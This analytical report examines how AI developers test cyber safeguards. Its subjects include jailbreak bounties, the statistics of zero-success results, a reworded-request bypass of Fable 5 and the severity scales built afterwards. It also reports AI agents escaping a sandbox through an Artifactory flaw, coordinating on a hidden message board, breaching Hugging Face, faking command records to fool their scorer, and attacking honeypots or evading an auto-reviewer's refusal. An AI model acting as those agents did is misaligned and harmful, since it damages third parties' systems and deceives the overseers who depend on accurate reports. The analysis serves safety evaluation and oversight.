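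A user whose request is blocked may still get help. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers Fable 5's classifiers goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model with its own safeguards. Anthropic concludes from this that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds only when the classifiers fire, and even then an attacker could still get some help from Opus 4.8.

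The number of blocks is a poor guide to the number of attacks prevented. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. Suppose the true figure is 4% and one session in 10,000 is a real attack. In a million sessions, the safeguards would trigger 40,000 times. At most 100 of those would involve an attacker, and the rest would interrupt people doing honest work. Anthropic deliberately accepts many false alarms as what it calls a safety margin, which is reasonable for a dangerous model.

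### An attacker that adapts

Anthropic learned more from a test in which the attacker could respond to being blocked. The attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful, and Anthropic told it to get other models to complete short offensive cyber tasks. It had up to 400 turns, and after a block it could return to an earlier point in the conversation. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. Both Opus targets had their default safeguards on.

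Two tests of the same safeguards could give very different results if only one lets an attacker return to the last successful step after a block. For example, if a task has five steps, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who has to complete all five without a block succeeds about once in 225,000 attempts. An attacker who can return to the last successful step needs only about 59 tries in total, on average.

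Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. It argues that the 5% that succeeded do not indicate a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. This is plausible, but it also limits what we can conclude from the other 95%. Blocking work that older models could do is only indirect evidence that the safeguards would block the much harder work that makes Fable 5 dangerous.

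For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven and improved the grading. It rightly ran the new test on older models too, because a change in the tasks could otherwise look like a change in the safeguards. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5, so the newer model was no harder for an adaptive attacker to break, despite its full marks for detection.

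OpenAI reports that its automated searches found "additional jailbreaks that elicited exploit-development assistance" from Astra, and that it put mitigations in place. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found or how much help the model gave, and it was still testing the mitigations against new and adapted attacks. The discovery is good evidence that OpenAI was looking hard, but also direct evidence that the safeguards had gaps shortly before release. Since the searches found several gaps, there are probably others they missed.

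One measured part of this work used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours spent searching for universal jailbreaks. The lower figure doesn't show that Astra got less scrutiny, because it covers only one portion of the effort and counts only the computing used by the model under attack, and OpenAI's automated attackers have become more efficient. For the same reasons, readers can't use the hours to compare the two models' safeguards. Hours measure how much computing a search used, and a developer could double them by running a poor attacker for twice as long.

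OpenAI's testers had inside information about the model and its policies, so a criminal might have needed much longer to find some of the same jailbreaks, or might never have found them.

### Retesting old jailbreaks

Developers also rerun old jailbreaks on each new model to check that earlier fixes still work, which is called regression testing. OpenAI found no material regressions in Astra. When its testers used previously reported cyber jailbreaks on ExploitBench, none led to a qualifying exploit.

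A developer should do well on this test because it has already seen the attacks and can train against them. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will stop the next jailbreak, though a bad one would be alarming. The same applies to a fix for a single known method. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one such method in over 99% of cases. That figure may be accurate without indicating how well Fable 5 would resist a different method.

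OpenAI partly addressed this by testing systematic variations of established attacks, which also produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. This is stronger evidence than replaying the originals, since criminals can make small changes too. But these variations were still close to known attacks, and OpenAI found its jailbreaks through a separate search for new techniques.

### When testers find nothing

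The four private firms attacked Astra through an interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. Some jailbreaks degrade a model's performance, so a jailbreak counted only if it unlocked forbidden behavior and left the model able to do useful work with it. OpenAI reports that none of the firms found a jailbreak that met both conditions.

A count of zero is compatible with a rate above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

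(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

Anthropic's tests give two larger samples. People invited to a private bounty, which paid for successful jailbreaks, made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 and none succeeded. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, later sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and got no complete working exploit from that model alone. The rule gives these upper bounds:

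- private bounty on Fable 5: 3/2,000 = 0.15% per submission
- Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1: 3/6,500 = 0.05% per request

Even 2,000 failed attempts in a row don't rule out a success rate of 0.15%. At that rate, attackers who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 15 times, so attacks could still succeed regularly once a model has many users.

The bounds also hold only if the n attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Testers usually take one idea and try many versions of it. If the 2,000 submissions came from only 40 different ideas, the bound would be 7.5%. For Astra, OpenAI reports the number of firms but not the number of attempts. If each of the four firms counts as one attempt, n is too small for the rule of three, and the exact calculation gives a bound of 53%. If the firms were a random sample of equally skilled teams, their result would be consistent with half of all such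 teams being able to break Astra's safeguards.

They weren't a random sample, and neither were the people in Anthropic's bounty. Anthropic screened the participants, gave them little time and didn't let them run large automated attacks. Criminals select themselves, and those who persist tend to have the most skill or the most to gain. The rest can wait for someone to publish a method. The hypothetical test of the Cyber Essentials controls had the same flaw.

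On the other hand, the tests may exaggerate a typical criminal's chance of success, because professional red-teamers know more about jailbreaks than most criminals do. The firms testing Astra also got feedback that an ordinary customer would not. But OpenAI's claim is about severe harm, and the people most likely to cause it are the least like a typical criminal.

Testers and developers can also disagree about whether a test found zero breaks. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1 across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its policy allowed the requests, because one case was a search for a flaw that ended in a repair, and each request in the other ten was defensive or educational. Anthropic may well be right that the classifiers worked as intended, but an underwriter would care more about whether the answers, taken together, brought an attacker closer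 to a working exploit.

### A thousand hours and six hours

Developers often report how long testers spent without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's largest figure comes from a public bounty it ran with the testing company Gray Swan, on a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June 2026, the bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took about 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which later ran the Zero Energy test, made progress against the final Fable 5 safeguards in far less time. AISI had also broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, as OpenAI acknowledges in that model's system card.

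| Tester and target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards to Fable 5 | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on a single task |
| Private bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
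| Trajectory Labs, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one approach, and about five more on another | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| AISI, Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some multi-step attacks; no reliable completion of long tasks |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Six hours | A universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied |
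| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from the model alone; no universal jailbreak |

These results are compatible if skilled testers achieve more per hour than ordinary ones. Suppose a top team needs 50 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and an ordinary bounty participant needs 50,000. In a thousand hours, ordinary participants would have about a 2% chance of finding one, while top teams would be almost certain to. Bounty participants averaged 36 seconds per attempt, which suggests that many attempts were quick variations.

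Anthropic discloses other limits of the bounty. Participants couldn't connect their own automated tools to the model or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The second restriction alone can make success thousands of times rarer, as the five-step example showed. The public bounty's target also had slightly different safeguards from Fable 5's.

The testers also had different goals. In Anthropic's bounty, they tried to get the model to complete entire offensive tasks, while AISI's first success on Fable 5 involved single questions and answers. A jailbreak that works only on single questions is less dangerous than one that lets the model carry out a whole attack. By that standard, the Fable 5 safeguards still gave useful protection when AISI reported its interim results.

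But the clearest disagreement is in the single-turn results. Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests, both directly and with 30 public jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. AISI got answers to offensive single-turn questions from the same launch version within hours. The partner's zero success rate was accurate for public jailbreaks, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as the rate for experts who develop their own.

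AISI warned against using its times to conclude that Fable 5 is more robust than GPT-5.5. It had little time with Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the time it took does not measure how robust the safeguards are compared with another model's. The results do show that a skilled government team could make progress against both models in hours or days.

That is roughly what Anthropic expected. It says its classifiers are not perfectly robust, but should "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and that it will update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. On this view, safeguards make attacks harder and give the developer time to fix weaknesses. This is a sensible way to run a product, but the residual risk then depends on how quickly the developer finds out about a jailbreak and how much an attacker can do before then.

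The GPT-5.5 case shows why a repaired safeguard needs its own test. OpenAI made several changes after AISI found the universal jailbreak, but AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5's launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. It describes those campaigns separately from AISI's test, so that result can't replace the missing confirmation.

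Later testers have had less success with Anthropic's models. AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking in February 2026 as an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply it to the Fable 5 safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions. It also found none in 74 hours of testing Fable 5.1. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor just ten weeks after Fable 5.1's system card came out. Probes that read a model's internal activity depend on the particular model, so safeguards that held up on one version need to be tested again on the next.

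OpenAI's summary of Astra's safeguards reports jailbreak tests by its own staff and four private firms, but none by AISI. Without an AISI test for comparison, readers can't tell whether the four firms found nothing because Astra's safeguards are much stronger than GPT-5.5's or because the firms are worse than AISI at breaking safeguards.

### Testing for actions nobody asked for

Jailbreak tests can't show whether Astra would break into systems on its own initiative, as the agents did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI tested this by giving models extremely hard or impossible tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It also left a honeypot, a tempting target that the models could attack instead of solving the assigned task.

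In the version of this test that OpenAI published in late September, with production cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the honeypot in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53%, while Astra never tried. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases, against 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had plenty of opportunities to give up and cheat. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal in 7.3% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and OpenAI again recorded no attempts by Astra.

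The rule of three applies here as well. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.3% was a single solved problem, there were between about 290 and 400 cases, and Astra's true rate of attacking the honeypot could be as high as about 1%. That would still be far below 59.6%. But a coding agent may run millions of tasks, and even a rate of one in 100,000 would then produce dozens of incidents, although few tasks would present a similar opportunity.

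A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger awareness of an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. A zero in a honeypot test is harder to trust if the model recognised the honeypot as a trap.

On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale, AISI reported that in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services that they rely on.) OpenAI, by contrast, had found that Astra was far less likely than its predecessor to attack a forbidden target. Both findings can be correct, because the two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. If so,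 OpenAI's result of zero is good evidence about honeypots like the ones it built, but much weaker evidence about other situations.

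## Rate a safeguard failure found after release

When someone finds a weakness after release, as AISI did with Astra, the developer has to judge how serious it is, then repair the safeguard, restrict the product or withdraw it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions about the same failure in Fable 5, and the model was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

### From release to suspension in three days

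Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on Thursday night about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the NSA replied that it believed someone could remove the model's guardrails.

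Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

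The government had never used export controls in this way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A Fable 5 customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June, the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. There were over 100 of them, made up of US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

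### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who believes she is the only outside expert to have read it. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

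Anthropic reports that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only tests of patches, but the two descriptions could refer to the same thing. A script that tests a patch often has to trigger the original flaw, so a defender might call it a test and an attacker could use it as the start of an exploit.

### Two readings of the same report

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, it said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

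Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in further tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Fable 5 had found. Eight models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the safeguard failure provided no uplift.

The administration considered the exposure far more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes officials' concern that the workaround had opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Evidence that weaker models could repeat one demonstration would do little to reassure someone who believed the workaround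 gave access to Mythos-level skill.

The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had responded. According to Fortune (2026), the White House AI adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only a demand to withdraw the model within 90 minutes. Anthropic's response might affect whether officials trust the company, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the jailbreak was.

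Anthropic measured severity by what the researchers had obtained, while officials were worried about what an attacker could obtain with the same method. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the first but weak evidence about the second, because the flaws the researchers obtained were evidently easy to find.

Suppose testers prepare 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones. An ordinary public model finds 18 of the easy flaws and one of the hard ones. Fable 5, told to "fix this code", finds 19 of the easy flaws and 12 of the hard ones. A test on the easy set would show almost no uplift, even though Fable 5 finds 11 more of the hard flaws than the public model does.

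A better test would be to use the bypass on Fable 5 with code whose flaws weaker models can't find, then compare the results with Mythos 5's. If Fable 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, the administration's fear would be justified. If it did no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic would be right about the technique as well as the report. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons in its post cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. The press accounts of the NSA's view give no test results.

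So the published evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained, but it doesn't settle what else the method could have done. Two weeks after the order, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still called the severity contested.

### What the repair achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behavior in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks legitimate coding and debugging more often. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often, so readers can't work out how many legitimate users lost help for each misuse prevented.

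The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but that claim does not appear in Anthropic's post.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. If the technique gave attackers no uplift, the repair prevented almost no harm, because they could get the same results elsewhere. The repair would prevent much more harm if the technique could find flaws that Opus 4.8 misses. Anthropic therefore made its service worse for users to close a gap it said was harmless. That makes more sense as a way to restore the government's confidence than to reduce risk.

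Moussouris had written that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the additional false alarms are the kind of drawback she had predicted. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic permitted much of the work that the researchers had needed a bypass to do in June.

### The draft severity scale

When the Amazon report arrived, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Developers will face the same problem again. Resilient Cyber cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

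Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
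- breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Capability gain and breadth describe how much damage an attacker could do, so they resemble what insurers call severity. The other two scores are closer to what insurers call frequency.

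If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a useless jailbreak could get a high total just because it was easy to use and widely known. A zero on any other axis doesn't stop the scoring, so a technique that works on only one flaw, which scores zero for breadth, can still be rated above CJS-0.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A CJS-4 jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if "several" means three, and 125 times as serious if it means five, so the levels can be used to rank jailbreaks but can't be converted into expected losses.

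Adding scores can also give very different dangers the same label, a problem Cox identified in risk matrices. Suppose a secret technique scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability. A well-known trick that helps only a little might score 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6, but only the secret technique could help an expert attack a bank.

Anthropic lets the scorer use judgement to raise the calculated level, but not to lower it. A scorer might raise it if the jailbreak produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair was likely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with others. The rule against lowering the level stops a developer from explaining away an embarrassing result.

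A developer can still influence the scores that go into the calculation. On Anthropic's reading, the Amazon technique provides no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0 whatever its scores on the other axes. An official who believed the technique gave access to Mythos-level skill would score capability gain near the top, and could add points for discoverability because Fortune (2026) had reported the three-word prompt within days of the order. The two sides could have used the scale to see exactly where they disagreed, but they would have needed the harder test to settle the dispute.

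### How Log4Shell falls to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used in a great deal of business software. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw:

1. In December 2021, the scorer assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, so capability gain is above zero and the scorer goes on to the other axes.
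2. Today, the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Capability gain is zero, so scoring stops at CJS-0.

The model does the same thing both times, and the level falls because the baseline has risen. This is the right result for uplift, since blocking the model today would not stop anyone from finding Log4Shell. But the flaw itself can still do harm, because a company that never patched its servers could suffer a very expensive attack.

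Scorers can go wrong by applying the zero to the whole technique. Testers often demonstrate a jailbreak on known flaws because this is easy to check and puts nobody at risk. But a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell might also get it to find a flaw that nobody knows about. The score should reflect the hardest task the technique can get the model to do, which scorers can learn only by trying it on harder targets.

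They also have to decide what to include in the baseline. Anthropic's draft refers to existing tools and publicly deployed resources, and its tests of the Amazon technique used publicly available models. A broader baseline would also include what attackers can get by jailbreaking other companies' models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, in tests that covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Counting such models would lower the capability gain of some Fable 5 jailbreaks, even though Fable 5 itself had not changed. A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools in the baseline.

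### The axes proposed by CNAS

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published its own four axes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). They overlap with Anthropic's but divide the problem differently.

| What the scorer asks | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm does it make possible that was out of reach before? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cyber | Universality, including unrelated fields such as biology |
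| Does it work for single answers, conversations or long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work does it take to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people could obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is the most useful axis to add. AISI got single answers from Fable 5 about two days before it got multi-step attacks, and a rating that included depth would have risen between the two. On Anthropic's scale, two scorers might reasonably record that change differently, one as greater breadth and the other as greater capability gain.

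CNAS gives no formula for combining its axes, so others couldn't check a level assigned under its scheme. It does specify that CAISI and the NSA should do the rating. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. The government would then match its response to the severity, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access. Testing variants would have addressed the main gap in the evidence about the Amazon technique.

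### One jailbreak and the whole deployment

A CJS level rates one jailbreak, but a model's residual risk also depends on how many jailbreaks exist and how long each stays open. Suppose two jailbreaks have the same level, and each leads to one additional successful attack every two days, at an average cost of $1.2 million per attack. If the developer closes one after four days and the other after 40, the first leads to $2.4 million in losses and the second to $24 million.

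A developer that fixes every known jailbreak could still have a dangerous product if outsiders keep finding new ones, and a CJS-0 finding can be a warning of this. Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but accepted a request to fix the same code, which suggests that its safeguards were responding partly to the wording. Even if the flaws in Amazon's report were trivial, an attacker might get other requests accepted by rewording them. Similarly, an insurer that learned ICS had multi-factor authentication only on its firewall would have had good reason to raise the premium, even before an attack had caused a loss.

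Resilient Cyber makes a related criticism based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was a model for Anthropic's scale. A CVSS severity score leaves out whether criminals are using a flaw and whether an organisation's systems are exposed to it. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS can get the same coverage with one-eighth of the repair work. The four CJS axes similarly leave out how many attackers are using a jailbreak. They also leave out what the model can reach, so the same technique gets the same level in a customer service chatbot as in an agent that runs a company's servers.

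FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closer to rating a deployment, because it estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably break a model's safeguards. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its July 2026 tests. This is useful evidence that the Amazon report did not reveal a general failure of Fable 5's safeguards, but the cost of a jailbreak is only one input to residual risk.

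The other objection is that developers would be scoring their own failures. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* says that companies listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote it, leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. Resilient Cyber wants an independent standards group to own the scale, and favours one run by OWASP, a software security organisation. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that OWASP project, but the objection to self-scoring doesn't depend on which group owns the scale.

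So far, the industry has kept control of how jailbreaks are rated. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, also modelled on CVSS, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale could make developers' ratings easier to compare, but it would not make them independent, because the Forum's members include developers whose models the system would cover.

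## Count the routes the safeguards do not cover

Jailbreak ratings deal with people who get past a model's safeguards, but a model like Astra could still contribute to an attack even if nobody found another jailbreak. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards for vetted users, and a criminal might take over one of their accounts. The model might break into a system that no user told it to attack, perhaps through an interface where the monitor can't stop it. Someone could also steal the model and run it without the developer's safeguards, or use another company's model.

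### Trusted access

Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders, raises Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits and from 7.4% to 76.9% for cyber red-teaming (authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences). OpenAI ran these tests to check that the safeguards didn't obstruct useful defensive work, and by that standard the results are good. But an exploit that shows a maintainer which flaw to fix could also help a criminal attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

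Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a harder test that includes bypassing logins and combining several exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports earlier models' results on that test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95%. It is available only through a higher tier, Daybreak Red, so the risk from the most dangerous requests depends largely on whom OpenAI admits to that tier.

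OpenAI also restricts Astra more tightly than the system card's results might suggest. According to OpenAI's current help page, Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue unless the user belongs to an organisation approved for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, although a few may have it as an exception.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how the company vets organisations. An applicant fills in a form, a verification firm called Persona checks the business, and OpenAI judges whether it is eligible and suitable. After approval, an administrator must switch on the reduced refusals for particular users or projects. Customers may use them only for internal work on systems they own or have permission to test. These checks can keep out a fake company, but they protect less well against a dishonest employee at a real one.

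To guard against account takeovers, OpenAI requires individual members to use hardware security keys, which are hard to phish. Organisations have had the easier option of attesting that their staff use a phishing-resistant login method. Travelers relied on a similar statement from ICS. OpenAI asks for more at the top tier, where organisations must enforce single sign-on. For GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialist model, OpenAI also verifies the security setup and by default accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, which makes a stolen API key much less useful.

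Even good account security leaves some risk in a large programme. If 2,000 trusted accounts each have an independent 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance of at least one takeover that year is 86%. Restricted access may already have failed once. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model for selected partners. A report of an investigation is weak evidence of a failure, but unauthorised access is a plausible route to the model.

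An intruder would still face some safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI said that trusted users of GPT-5.5 still could not get help with credential theft, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. But these uses are hard to separate from legitimate security work. In August, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6-Cyber answering a request for a tool that gets round a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that can keep a user logged in. A security tester might need this tool for an authorised job, but a thief could use the same code on a victim's computer.

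### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on the ExploitGym hacking exercises, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a shared service called Artifactory. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

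The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents found users' credentials that were already exposed online and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, took part with reduced safeguards.

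Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal answers.

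The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, all on a small scale. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had not built that check.

No malicious user was involved, so vetting customers or banning accounts would not have stopped the attack. The agents' failures were also not independent. One agent found working credentials and posted them for the others, and more than 90% of the agents established on the board joined once the attack began. Multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of agents would miss how their failures build on each other.

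### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI argues that customers have protections the test lacked. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it believed its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented" the incident. The technical report makes a weaker claim in its heading, that they "would have detected" it, and gives three pieces of evidence:

- the classifiers for public products would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe
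- in a new test, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its former level when they ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product
- auto-review, in which a second model checks commands that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested

OpenAI describes the second and third results as preliminary.

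Detecting an attack may not stop it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and noticed the message board, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

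An automatic block would not have depended on staff making the right decision. But auto-review protects only customers who use it. In August, OpenAI was still urging Daybreak customers to switch to it from a mode that gave agents full access, even though those customers were subject to reduced safeguards.

The classifier and auto-review results come from retrospective tests, which apply a safeguard to records of an earlier event. These tests use real behavior, and a failure would be very informative. A success is weaker evidence because the investigators already know what happened and the recorded agents can't respond to a block. During the event itself, the agents got past the repaired Artifactory within two days.

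The Codex result comes from a new test, so the agents could behave differently. It is also hard to tell how much a hundredfold reduction would lower the harm. If it had applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Without hundreds of helpers, those seven might have failed, or one might still have found the exposed credentials and broken in.

METR's investigation does not establish how well the safeguards work, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question and METR did not check the company's own report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants fuller investigations that examine whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes of an incident.

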